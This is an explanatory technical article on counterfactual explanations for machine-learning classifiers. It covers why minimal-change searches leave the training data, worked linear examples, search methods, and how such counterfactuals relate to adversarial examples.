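# Counterfactual explanations that leave the training data: how they arise, how to detect them and how common they are

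## Counterfactual explanations and the data they should stay near

A counterfactual explanation accounts for an automated decision by describing a changed input for which the decision would have gone the other way. Lending is the usual example. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a 32-year-old with a yearly income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her current account. The bank's model refuses her a loan, and she is told that a balance of $14,000 would have led to approval. She may find that a lot of money, but she can picture an applicant who has it. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, use the absurd suggestion of earning a negative amount of money as a warning. The bank's model might well approve an application that listed a negative income, but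 no real applicant could have one.

Counterfactual explanations carry some legal weight in Europe. A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, and the dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far a variation in the personal data would have led to a different result, but handing over the algorithm alone would not be enough. Günther and colleagues also cite Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which under certain circumstances gives affected people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation.

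### What a counterfactual method searches for

A classifier is a function that takes an input x and returns a class. The input is a list of numbers, such as a loan applicant's age, income and balance, or the pixel values of an image. Many classifiers compute a score f(x), such as a probability of repayment, and then compare it with a threshold. The inputs whose score equals the threshold form the decision boundary, which in the loan example separates the applicants the bank lends to from those it refuses.

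A counterfactual for x is a changed version x' that the classifier assigns to a different class, usually one the user chose. Search methods sometimes fail to reach the chosen class, so researchers call a counterfactual valid only if the classifier assigns it to that class. Validity depends only on the classifier, so the application with negative income is valid once its score clears the threshold. *CEL* (2026), a library and benchmark for counterfactual methods, therefore measures validity separately from proximity to the original input, sparsity (the fraction of features that change) and plausibility, which it estimates with a statistical model of how likely each input is.

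Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, brought the idea into machine learning. In their example, a refused applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. The ideal counterfactual, as they see it, alters the original values as little as possible. They express this as a search for the x' that makes the following sum as small as possible:

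(f(x') − s)² + λ·d(x, x')

Here s is the target score. The first term is zero when x' has exactly that score and grows as the score moves away from it. The second term contains a distance d, which is zero when x' equals x and grows as x' moves away from x. The distance weight λ sets how much a unit of distance counts relative to a miss in the score. When λ is large, the solution stays close to x and is still refused, so the user lowers λ and solves the problem again until the score is close enough to s. Wachter and colleagues put λ on the score term, so in their version it has to rise. The form above follows Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*. They still describe increasing λ, which is correct for Wachter's version but not for this one.

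A linear score makes the role of λ easy to check. If f(x) = w·x + b and d is the squared Euclidean distance, the closed-form solution that Pawelczyk and colleagues give reduces to a step along w that leaves a fraction λ/(λ + ‖w‖²) of the original gap between f(x) and s. For ‖w‖ = 1, a λ of 1 leaves half the gap, 0.1 leaves about 9% and 0.01 about 1%. No positive λ closes the gap, so the user has to accept a small tolerance or place s slightly beyond the threshold. With a neural network, the search can also get stuck in a local minimum, so Wachter and colleagues run it several times from random starting points and keep the best result.

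Neither term depends on whether anyone like x' exists. The distance can take the data into account, and the choice of distance matters a good deal. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, their entrance exam score and their race, which the dataset records as 0 or 1. They then searched for changes that would bring each student's prediction to the average. With plain squared Euclidean distance, the answers included a race of 0.3. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search instead produced impossible grade-point averages, changing one student's from 3.7 to −1.6 and another's from 2.7 to 8.4.

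They got sensible values by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of its typical spread, and adding up the results. Grade-point averages then stayed the same, and most of the change was in the exam score. But this scaling treats each feature separately, so a counterfactual can still combine two ordinary values that never occur together.

### The data manifold

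Many loan applicants are 25, and many others have worked for 22 years, but no applicant fits both descriptions, because that person would have started work at three. On a plot of years of employment against age, real applicants fill a wedge, and the corner above it is empty. Adding a third column, age at first job, makes the pattern tighter. For anyone who has worked without a break, age at first job plus years of employment equals current age, so these applicants lie on a thin sheet in three-dimensional space.

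Researchers call the region where real data lie the data manifold. It is often thin and may be curved, and a point away from it is off-manifold. Some methods use handwritten rules to describe dependencies between features. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) includes a rule that if a counterfactual gives an applicant a higher degree, it must also raise their age by at least four years.

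With images, nobody can list the rules, and the empty part of the space is vastly larger. A picture from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, consists of 150,528 numbers at the usual size, and choosing them at random practically never produces a picture of anything. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) used the distances between neighboring images to estimate how many variables it would take to describe such a collection. The estimates were 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on how many neighbors were counted, and 7 to 13 for the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates the idea with a collection of faces, where a move along the manifold changes the expression or the pose and the result is still a face. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that the manifold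 hypothesis for natural images is controversial and that one cannot be sure a given dataset is a sample from near a manifold. The argument here relies only on the weaker claim that most of the input space contains no real data.

### Why a classifier answers where it has seen nothing

Training adjusts a classifier's parameters until its predictions fit the labels of the training examples, often with a penalty on large parameter values. Nothing in this procedure checks predictions in the empty corner of the chart, but the classifier still returns a class there because it is defined on the whole input space. A linear score that adds points for each year of employment does so for the 25-year-old with 22 years of employment just as it does for a 50-year-old. A decision tree that approves everyone with more than ten years of employment also approves this impossible applicant.

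The effect is more striking in image classifiers. *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (Dube, 2018) describes a procedure that starts from pure noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the probability of some class. The final image can still look like noise to a person, even though the network assigns it to that class with high probability.

A classifier artifact is a prediction that the training data in that region do not support. Laugel and colleagues call such predictions "improvisations". To produce some, they trained a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw strongly curved boundaries, on two features of the iris flower data and deliberately set its regularization parameter high. The classifier assigned two small patches to one species although they contained no training flowers. For a nearby flower, both counterfactual methods they tried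 returned a point inside a patch.

They do not consider such patches harmful for prediction, since a classifier has to extend to new inputs somehow. An artifact is also not necessarily a mistake. If no applicant in the training data has a balance above $1 million, approving one with $50 million has no support in the data but is probably right. Artifacts are a problem for explanations because x' and its predicted class look the same whether or not the training data support the prediction.

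### Three questions behind "off-manifold"

People who call a counterfactual off-manifold may have any of three questions in mind, and the answers can differ for the same point.

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, finds two main ways to check whether a counterfactual lies in a region with data. Some studies estimate how likely the point is under the data distribution or whether it is an outlier, and others measure its distance to training examples. Laugel and colleagues measure distance with a ratio. They divide the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest correctly classified training example of its class by the distance from that example to its own nearest neighbor in the class. For one iris flower, two methods gave counterfactuals with ratios of 0.82 and 12.98, so the second counterfactual was about thirteen times as far from the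 nearest training example as that example was from its own neighbor.

A point can lie on the data manifold even if it falls in a gap in the training set, because the training set is only a sample. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) illustrates this with a hypothetical lender that considers salary and number of pets. A negative number of pets is meaningless and five million pets are unrealistic, but a person with a €29,000 salary and four pets may not have applied yet.

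A counterfactual is connected to real examples if a path leads from it to a correctly classified training example without leaving the predicted class. A patch like the ones in the iris experiment can lie right beside the training data and still be cut off from every example of its class. It is also common for a counterfactual to be connected but far from the data. A linear classifier has only one region of approval, so every valid counterfactual, even one with an income no one has ever earned, is connected to every approved applicant in the training data.

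A counterfactual that changes the classifier's prediction may not change the true class, and this cannot be checked from the classifier alone. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) gives the case of someone who opens dummy credit card accounts, which raises their credit score without changing their ability to repay. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine a model that predicts insurance risk partly from whether the car is a minivan, because choice of car correlates with how defensively people drive. An owner who switches to a minivan gets a better prediction but drives as before. Such a counterfactual can lie among many real, correctly classified minivan owners, so it can meet both the data and connection criteria even though the owner's true class stays the same.

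This question also bears on whether a counterfactual is an adversarial example, although Wachter and colleagues call the adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". It does not always have an answer. Freiesleben notes that some inputs have no true class, either because experts disagree about them or because they are too unrealistic.

A counterfactual can stay near the training data and still give advice that a person can't act on. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) mentions a rejected applicant who is told that he would have got the loan had he been ten years younger. Any bank's records include applicants of that age, but he can't change his age.

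### Advice to a person and inspection of a model

How much each question matters depends on the counterfactual's purpose. Wachter and colleagues list three aims: to help people understand a decision, to give them grounds to contest it, and to tell them what to change. König and colleagues group the field's uses into advising an affected person (recourse) and inspecting the model (audit), which have different standards.

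Advice must propose values that are possible together and must not require changes the person cannot make. The recipient will also assume things the advice does not state. The applicant in Günther and colleagues' example might raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34 with the required balance. She would be assuming that her higher income does no harm and that being two years older makes no difference. If the counterfactual lay in a small region of approval, either change could move her out of it, and she would be rejected despite having the required balance.

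*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König et al., 2022) is stricter still and requires advice to improve the true outcome as well as the prediction. It argues that any other advice amounts to recommending that people fool the predictor. It also gives a practical reason. Once enough people have bought minivans to lower their premiums, the link between minivans and careful driving weakens, and following the advice no longer lowers the premium under a retrained model.

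Someone who inspects a model wants to know what it does, including outside the data, so König and colleagues ask for explanations that are as faithful to the model as possible for this purpose. An approval for the 25-year-old with 22 years of employment is useless as advice, but it is quite useful for finding faults in the model. In the law school experiment, once race had to be 0 or 1, the closest counterfactual for each of the two Black students in the published sample changed their race to white, under all three distances that Wachter and colleagues tried. No student can act on that, but it is evidence that the predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race played no part.

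A method that returns only actions that improve the true outcome hides the weaknesses an auditor is looking for, and König and colleagues concede that their restriction reduces insight into the model. They propose that the lender guarantee only this kind of advice and give a separate audit explanation to anyone who requests it.

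## How a search for the smallest change leaves the data

A distance-minimal search returns the valid counterfactual nearest to the original input. An example with only two features can show how this counterfactual may fall outside the training data even when the classifier is accurate and the search works perfectly.

### A worked example

Suppose the data lie along a horizontal line in a plane. The first feature, x1, varies widely, and its sign determines the class. The second, x2, is noise around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02 and has nothing to do with the class. Training has produced the score

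f(x) = x1 + 5·x2

and the classifier predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. The weight of 5 looks large, but on real data 5·x2 has a standard deviation of only 0.1. If no example has an x1 between −0.5 and 0.5, x2 has to be at least five standard deviations from zero to cause an error, so the classifier is almost perfectly accurate.

The negative example (−1, 0) has a score of −1. The shortest route to a linear boundary follows the weight vector w, here (1, 5). Pawelczyk and colleagues give a closed-form solution for the step that brings the score to zero, −f(x)·w/‖w‖². Since ‖w‖² = 1 + 25 = 26, the step is (1/26, 5/26) and ends at about (−0.96, 0.19). Its length is 1/√26, or about 0.196. The data line meets the boundary at (0, 0), which is a distance of 1 from the example, about five times as far.

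The search therefore barely changes x1, the feature that matters. With x1 at −0.96, the true class is still negative, and x2 is 9.6 standard deviations from the line. A point just beyond this one is a valid counterfactual and, like every valid counterfactual for a linear classifier, is connected to the training examples of its class.

The weight on x2 does not have to be as large as 5, and the table repeats the calculation for other weights. The last column gives the share of all examples that the classifier gets wrong if x1 follows a standard normal distribution, which puts many examples close to zero. The formula for this share comes from Tanay and Griffin's *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016).

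| Weight on x2 | Nearest boundary point | Distance | Standard deviations off the line | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (−0.01, 0.10) | 0.995 | 5.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 | (−0.50, 0.50) | 0.707 | 25 | 0.6% |
| 5 | (−0.96, 0.19) | 0.196 | 9.6 | 3.2% |
| 20 | (−1.00, 0.05) | 0.050 | 2.5 | 12% |

With a weight of 0.1, the counterfactual is five standard deviations off the line, even though x1 changes almost as much as it should. With a weight of 20, x1 hardly changes, but the counterfactual is only 2.5 standard deviations off the line because the boundary runs so close to the data. A test that measures only distance from the data would rate this last counterfactual the best of the four, although it is the least informative about the class.

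### Why training leaves the weight alone

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how strongly the training loss depends on it. With a linear score, each example's contribution to a weight's adjustment is proportional to the example's value of that feature. Typical values are around 1 for x1 and 0.02 for x2, so the contributions to the second weight are about fifty times smaller. They also largely cancel, because x2 is positive as often as negative in both classes. The weight on x2 therefore stays close to its initial value, and it would not change at all if x2 were zero in every example.

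Tanay and Griffin show the same thing geometrically. If the data do not vary in some direction, a linear boundary can tilt along it by any angle short of 90 degrees without changing any prediction on the data. If the data vary slightly in that direction, tilting the boundary still changes few predictions. In their example, the variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance in the other, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes 0.2% of the predictions.

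A weight of 5 may also have been small during training, because many people first standardize their features, dividing each one by its standard deviation. The standard deviation of x2 is 0.02, so a weight of 0.1 on the standardized x2 equals a weight of 0.1/0.02 = 5 on the original.

The departure from the data is harder to see when there are many features. If we replace x2 with a hundred independent features, each with a standard deviation of 0.02 and a weight of 0.5, the classifier is exactly as accurate as before, ‖w‖² is still 26, and the nearest boundary point is still 0.196 away. But each of the hundred features changes by only 0.96 standard deviations, so every value looks ordinary, even though all hundred never lean in the favorable direction at once in the data.

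Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer. They assume that the data lie exactly on a linear subspace, which leaves ℓ of the d input directions unused. Each training step changes the hidden neurons' weights only by adding multiples of training examples. These examples have no component in the unused directions, so the weights in those directions keep their random initial values.

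These leftover weights make the score sensitive to changes that no training example contains. If k of the m hidden neurons are active for an input, the gradient in the unused directions is at least √(kℓ/(2md)) with high probability. With half the neurons active and nine tenths of the directions unused, this bound is about 0.47, regardless of the number of dimensions. Melamed and colleagues also prove that when the unused directions sufficiently outnumber the neurons, a step in these directions alone flips the class. The step has the same direction for every input on the subspace and differs only in length.

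Real data meet the assumption only roughly. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs made of 3,072 numbers each, 216 directions hold 95% of the variance and the other directions hold the remaining 5%. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) notes that one cannot calculate ℓ exactly for a real dataset. Whether the theorem extends to curved manifolds is an open problem.

### Search without gradients

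The calculation above needs the weights, but many counterfactual methods have to work without them. A random forest averages the votes of many decision trees, so its score is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the splits, which makes its gradient useless. An outside auditor may only be able to submit inputs and read the predictions.

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, designed a method for this situation called Growing Spheres. It needs the input, the classifier's predictions and nothing else, not even training data:

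1. Draw n random points from a ball of radius η around the input.
2. If the classifier assigns any of them to a different class, halve the radius and draw again, until no such point turns up.
3. Draw n points from the shell around the ball, then from the next shell, and so on outward. Stop when a shell contains a point of a different class, and keep the closest such point.
4. Restore the features to their original values one at a time, starting with the smallest change. Stop when the class flips back, and return the last point before that.

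Their experiments use n = 10,000 and η = 0.001. The loop in the printed pseudocode moves outward before its first draw, so an implementation that follows it never samples the shell between η and 2η.

On the two-feature example in its original units, the growing shells first meet the positive class near (−0.96, 0.19). Step 4 then tries to restore x1, because it changed less than x2. That takes the score back to about −0.04, so both changes stay. If the random draw had overshot slightly and put x2 above 0.2, restoring x1 would have succeeded, and the final counterfactual would have left x1, the only relevant feature, unchanged.

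In high dimensions, random sampling also overestimates the smallest change. For a linear score with 784 inputs, the best of 10,000 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.14 with the shortest route to the boundary, so the search has to go about seven times as far as necessary. Most of the change it finds is random noise spread over all features, and step 4 can remove only part of this noise.

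Laugel and colleagues tried the method on a classifier that tells handwritten eights from nines. The method changed at most 62 of the 784 pixels in any test image, many of them in the lower left, where closing a loop turns a 9 into an 8. But neither of the two counterfactuals printed in the paper is a proper digit, and Laugel and colleagues think a person would probably still see one of them as a noisy 9. They accept this because the method is meant to give insight into the classifier, even if the points it generates are absurd.

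Genetic searches score a population of candidates on their predicted class and distance from the input, keep the best, and create new ones by mixing the feature values of two candidates and altering a few at random. If the first candidates come from real data, mixing produces values that real people have, but possibly in combinations that nobody has. Rule-based searches look for a small set of conditions to change, such as "more than ten years of employment". These conditions come from the classifier itself or from a simple decision tree fitted to its predictions near the input. Each rule covers a box of inputs, including any corners that contain no data. Rules from a fitted tree may also differ from the classifier's predictions, so their counterfactuals need to be checked against the classifier.

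### What these searches find in trees and kernels

An ensemble of trees can approve an applicant unlike anyone in its training data even if every tree is accurate. For example, three trees might each test one condition: income above $40,000, savings above $20,000 or debt below $5,000. If every approved applicant in the training data meets all three conditions and every refused applicant meets none, each tree classifies them all correctly. But a majority vote also approves someone with large savings, no debt and no income. The data contains no one like that, so training could not correct the vote. A search that changes as few features as possible will stop once two of the three conditions are met.

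Ensembles that add up scores can also produce isolated regions. Suppose a model approves applicants who score at least 1. One tree adds 0.6 for incomes within a certain band, and another adds 0.6 for ages within a band. Only applicants in both bands reach 1, with a total of 1.2. If no training example falls in both bands, their overlap remains a rectangle of approvals surrounded by refusals, unless changing some other feature connects it to other approvals.

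A support vector machine with a radial kernel, the kind that produced the empty patches in the iris experiment, computes its score as a constant plus a sum of bumps. Each bump is centered on a training example, points up for one class and down for the other, and fades with distance. Only the constant remains far from all the data, so the classifier assigns all remote inputs to the same class. An example at the outer edge of the other class may be closer to this empty outer region than to any real example of the target class, in which case a search for the smallest change will move outward. Nearer the data, tall bumps of opposite sign can combine to create small isolated regions of a class that contain no examples.

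Laugel and colleagues produced their islands by setting C, the support vector machine's penalty for training errors, to 50. A high C means weak regularization, although they describe it as strong, and lets the classifier use taller bumps to fit individual examples.

### Competing accounts of why such regions exist

Most research on this question is about adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong even though their true class stays the same. Three accounts matter most for counterfactuals, and any of them could explain how the classifier x1 + 5·x2 arose.

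Melamed and colleagues tested the account illustrated by the worked example, which is based on directions the data do not constrain. They trained three-layer networks on MNIST handwritten digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace, and made the first layer's initial weights smaller. Flipping a prediction then required larger changes off the data subspace, while changes within it worked almost as easily as before. Penalizing large weights had a similar effect in small examples, because the penalty shrinks the weights left over from initialization at every training step. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, removes the boundary's tilt along low-variance directions. In its experiments, training against stronger attacks left the adversarial examples closer to the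 image manifold.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured how much room classifiers leave for such examples. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network gave one class a probability above 90%. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real images of a class varied in about 10 by the same measure. The 3,060 is partly due to the starting points, since random noise already varies in every direction. But the starting noise cannot explain why, across 18 networks, those with a lower figure tended to be more robust and to have class regions farther from any given image.

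Another explanation is that the classifier is using real patterns. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues proposed that data contain features that predict the class well but can be reversed by a small change. People do not notice these "non-robust" features, but classifiers learn them because they improve accuracy. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the 2019 study's central experiment on CIFAR-10. They changed each training image slightly until a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and then labeled it with that class. Nearly all these labels look wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images still classified 62.0% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so the small changes must have contained information about the real classes.

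The two-feature classifier could also have arisen this way. Let x1 be centered on −1 in one class and 1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and let x2 be centered on −0.002 and 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If both features are normally distributed and independent within each class, and the classes are equally common, the most accurate classifier is x1 + 5·x2. The data then support the weight on x2, whose signal is faint, but only over the range of x2 values observed. The counterfactual at (−0.96, 0.19) lies far outside that range.

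Tanay and Griffin instead blame overfitting. They made images with random noise in the left half and solid black or white in the right half, and a linear support vector machine learned to ignore the left half. To move an image to the boundary, they had to turn its right half gray. Next they replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which no rule can classify reliably. The boundary hardly moved with regularization, but without it the classifier fitted every noise image by tilting its boundary about 87 degrees, and barely visible changes could then flip its predictions. On handwritten threes and sevens, weak regularization likewise raised the test error and shifted the weights toward directions in which the data vary little.

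Overfitting does not fully explain adversarial examples. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) attributes them to the geometry of models and cites the early finding that they transfer between architectures and training sets, which they should not do if they are accidents of one training run. Tanay and Griffin's evidence for the overfitting explanation comes from linear classifiers, and they offered it as a hypothesis for deep networks.

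Researchers have not settled on one account, and *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still lists several. Crawford and colleagues give good reason to think that more than one is right, and that the size of the change decides which one applies. They trained four more networks of the same design from different random starting weights and checked whether these also responded to changes that had fooled the first network. When each color value could change by at most 1/255 of its range, 64.3% of the changes that fooled the first network shifted the other networks' average output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between real images of the two classes. When the limit was 8/255, the share was 0.2%.

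A distance-minimal search looks for the smallest changes, so it is likely to find many that work on only one network. How many is uncertain, because Crawford and colleagues looked for the strongest effect within a fixed limit, while a counterfactual search usually stops at the decision boundary. These changes are also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues deliberately made examples that did not carry over to other networks, about 86% returned to their original class after random cropping, flipping, rotation and color changes, compared with 4.5% of ordinary adversarial examples.

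### Choices that make the failure likelier

The person who runs the search chooses the distance measure, and in the two-feature example this choice alone determines whether the counterfactual leaves the data. The next table uses the same classifier, x1 + 5·x2, and the same starting point, (−1, 0), and assumes that x1 has a standard deviation of 1.

| What the distance adds up | Nearest boundary point | Standard deviations off the line |
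|---|---|---|
| Absolute changes | (−1.00, 0.20) | 10 |
| Squared changes | (−0.96, 0.19) | 9.6 |
| Squared changes ÷ standard deviation | (−0.33, 0.07) | 3.3 |
| Squared changes ÷ variance | (−0.01, 0.002) | 0.1 |
| Absolute changes ÷ median absolute deviation | (0, 0) | 0 |

People often measure distance by absolute changes because this leads to explanations that change few features. Without scaling, only the irrelevant feature changes here. Wachter and colleagues describe one of their distances as normalized by the standard deviation, but their printed formula (third row) divides a squared change by the standard deviation instead of the variance, so the units still matter.

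Scaling each feature separately helps only if the direction in which the data vary least lines up with a feature's axis. If the plane is turned by 45 degrees so that the data lie along a diagonal, both features have the same spread, and dividing by it makes no difference. Minimizing squared changes again leads to a point 9.6 standard deviations off the line, and minimizing absolute changes leads to one 8.3 off. Real dependencies, such as the one between age and years of employment, are usually diagonal like this.

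Scaling the features before training has the opposite effect, because it enlarges thin directions and makes it easier for the classifier to rely on them. Tanay and Griffin rescaled their threes and sevens so that every direction had the same variance. The classifier's test error was 1.5%, but a change of around 10⁻¹⁸ in the original pixel values could flip a prediction. It is therefore risky to train on standardized features and then measure distance in the original units.

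Most searches also stop as soon as the class changes. When Wachter and colleagues asked what would bring patients' predicted diabetes risk to 0.5, their answers had a score of 0.51. A search that stops this early can end on an island where the score only just exceeds the threshold. Requiring a higher score rules out these islands, and with a radial kernel it can also rule out the remote region where only the constant is left. It does not help when the boundary is tilted. In the two-feature example, requiring a score of 1 doubles the step and leads to (−0.92, 0.38), which is 19 standard deviations off the line. Similarly, in the iris experiment of Laugel and colleagues, the counterfactual far from the training data came from a method that looks for the highest class probability within a set distance, while the nearby one came from Growing Spheres, which stops at the boundary.

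A search that treats categorical features as continuous can return values that no real applicant has. One-hot encoding gives each possible value its own column, so a tenant might be (1, 0) and a homeowner (0, 1). No real applicant is (0.6, 0.4), so training never tests what the classifier does there. Suppose owning a home adds 1 to a linear score and a tenant needs another 0.4 to be approved. The search can stop at (0.6, 0.4), and rounding that result gives (1, 0), a tenant who is refused. Limiting the values to between 0 and 1 does not prevent this. Wachter and colleagues ran the search once for each value of race and kept the closer answer, which is reliable but takes many runs when there are several categorical features.

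The risk of leaving the data grows with the number of directions in which the data hardly vary but the classifier still responds, and images have a great many of these. Adding features does not by itself increase the risk. When Tanay and Griffin enlarged their digits from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, the changes needed to fool a linear classifier looked just as large as before. Wachter and colleagues concluded that counterfactuals would not reliably explain image classifications until researchers could better describe where real images lie.

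## When a counterfactual is an adversarial example

DeepFool, a 2016 attack on image classifiers, looks for the smallest change that makes a classifier assign an image to another class. Wachter and colleagues called its output a counterfactual by a different name, but they saw two differences between this output and a good explanation. Attacks usually spread small changes over many features, while an explanation should change only a few. The altered images also seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, and Wachter and colleagues think it is at least as important for an explanation to describe a possible situation as one close to the original.

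Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that neither sparsity nor physical possibility separates counterfactuals from adversarial examples. Other researchers had found that changing a single, visible pixel was usually enough to make a network misclassify an image, and such a change is very sparse. Attack images also still fool networks after someone prints them and photographs them with a cheap camera, so they are physically possible. Freiesleben adds that a better distance measure may not help, because many attack images look almost identical to the originals and any sensible measure would count them as close.

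### The same step on a linear classifier

Pawelczyk and colleagues worked out how far the two kinds of search agree, first in a 2021 preprint and then in a 2022 conference paper. They replace the classifier near x with a linear score f(x) = w·x + b and measure distance by the sum of squared changes. If δ is the change x' − x and m is the gap s − f(x), the counterfactual search minimizes

(w·δ − m)² + λ‖δ‖²

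At the minimum, the gradient with respect to δ is zero, which gives

λδ = (m − w·δ)·w

The right-hand side is a number times w, so δ must be a multiple of w. Writing δ = a·w turns the equation into λa = m − a‖w‖², and solving for a gives

δ = (s − f(x))·w / (λ + ‖w‖²)

DeepFool's step is −f(x)·w/‖w‖². The counterfactual step is the same when the target score s is 0 and the distance weight λ tends to 0. λ can't equal 0, because the distance term would vanish and every point with the target score would be equally good. With any other target, the two results end up |s|/‖w‖ apart as λ tends to 0. If f is the log-odds of repayment, s = 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5. A lender that wants a 70% probability has an s of about 0.85, so its counterfactuals go past the point where DeepFool stops.

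The preprint instead gives the condition λ* = ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1), which does not follow from its lemma. The lemma is correct, but Pawelczyk and colleagues dropped a factor of 1/λ when they simplified it in the appendix. This makes the step λ times too long, and λ* is the value at which the wrong step would reach the target. With the correct formula, setting λ to λ* leaves 1/‖w‖² of the gap to the target, or half of it when ‖w‖² is 2. When ‖w‖² is below 1, λ* is negative and the step leads away from the boundary. The published version restores the factor and gives the correct condition, λ → 0.

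The second attack in the comparison, by Carlini and Wagner, minimizes c·ℓ(x') + d(x, x'). The loss ℓ is zero once the class has flipped, and c sets its weight. For two classes and a linear score, ℓ is max(0, −2f(x')), and as long as x' has not crossed the boundary the best change is δ = c·w. The distance between the attack's result and the counterfactual is then

|m/(λ + ‖w‖²) − c|·‖w‖

This goes to zero if λ tends to 0 and c = m/‖w‖², the condition Pawelczyk and colleagues give. With s = 0, any larger c also works, because moving past the boundary doesn't reduce the loss. All three methods then return the nearest boundary point.

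Pawelczyk and colleagues also state an upper bound on this distance:

‖(m/λ)·(I − wwᵀ/(λ + ‖w‖²)) − c·I‖·‖w‖

The bound is loose because it uses the matrix's largest effect in any direction, while the two results differ only along w. The matrix scales vectors perpendicular to w by a factor of |m/λ − c|, which grows without limit as λ shrinks. In the two-feature example, where ‖w‖² is 26 and m is 1, setting λ to 0.01 and c to 1/26 gives a bound of about 510, but the actual distance is less than 0.0001. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that none of their real datasets violated the bound, but that is weak evidence of similarity when the bound can be this large.

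The agreement also depends on squared distance. Pawelczyk and colleagues correctly note that their result can absorb the feature weights in the distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend, but that distance also sums absolute changes. On a linear classifier, minimizing that sum normally changes only one feature, while DeepFool changes every feature with a nonzero weight in the classifier.

### Attacks that search near the data

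Some attacks deliberately produce realistic inputs. In 2018 Zhao and colleagues introduced "natural adversarial examples", which they find by searching the latent space of a generative model. C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method, also searches a latent space. If I is the encoder that turns an input into latent coordinates, G the decoder that turns them back and h the classifier, the two methods solve these problems:

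- C-CHVAE: find the smallest ‖δ‖ for which h(G(I(x) + δ)) ≠ h(x).
- Natural adversarial examples: find the smallest ‖z' − I(x)‖ for which h(G(z')) ≠ h(x).

Substituting z' = I(x) + δ turns the second problem into the first. For this to work, Pawelczyk and colleagues have to assume that both methods use the same encoder and decoder and that C-CHVAE holds no protected features fixed. The original methods use different kinds of generative model, so their answers can differ in practice.

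Even when the two methods share a model, their outputs can differ, because both draw random points from a widening region. Pawelczyk and colleagues bound the distance between the results by L(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the search radii at which the methods succeed and L limits how much the decoder can magnify a distance. The same bound holds for any two points decoded from within those radii, whatever method produced them. The equivalence of the two problems is more informative, because it means that a search confined to realistic inputs can still be an attack.

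### How closely the outputs agree

Pawelczyk and colleagues then compared the methods on three datasets. Adult describes 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS covers 10,000 defendants, and the task is to predict whether a defendant is released on bail. German Credit has 1,000 credit applications. For each dataset they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network, which reached accuracies between 71% and 85%. They scaled every feature to lie between 0 and 1, let all features change, and searched for inputs that would turn an unfavorable prediction into a favorable one.

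Their first measure is a match rate. A counterfactual and an adversarial example match if the distance between them, divided by the square root of the number of columns, is below a threshold of 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1. The gradient search of Wachter and colleagues matched DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack well even at strict thresholds, and C-CHVAE matched the natural adversarial examples. But with 25 columns and a threshold of 0.1, two inputs can differ by almost half the full range of one feature and still match. A counterfactual and an adversarial example that change the original input in opposite directions also match if each change is shorter than 0.25.

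The second measure avoids this problem by ignoring the size of the changes. It ranks the features by how each method changed them and calculates the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same.

| Data and classifier | Gradient search and Carlini-Wagner | Gradient search and DeepFool | C-CHVAE and natural adversarial examples | Pairs from different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
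| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.57–0.68 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.65–0.71 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Adult, neural network | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.63–0.74 |
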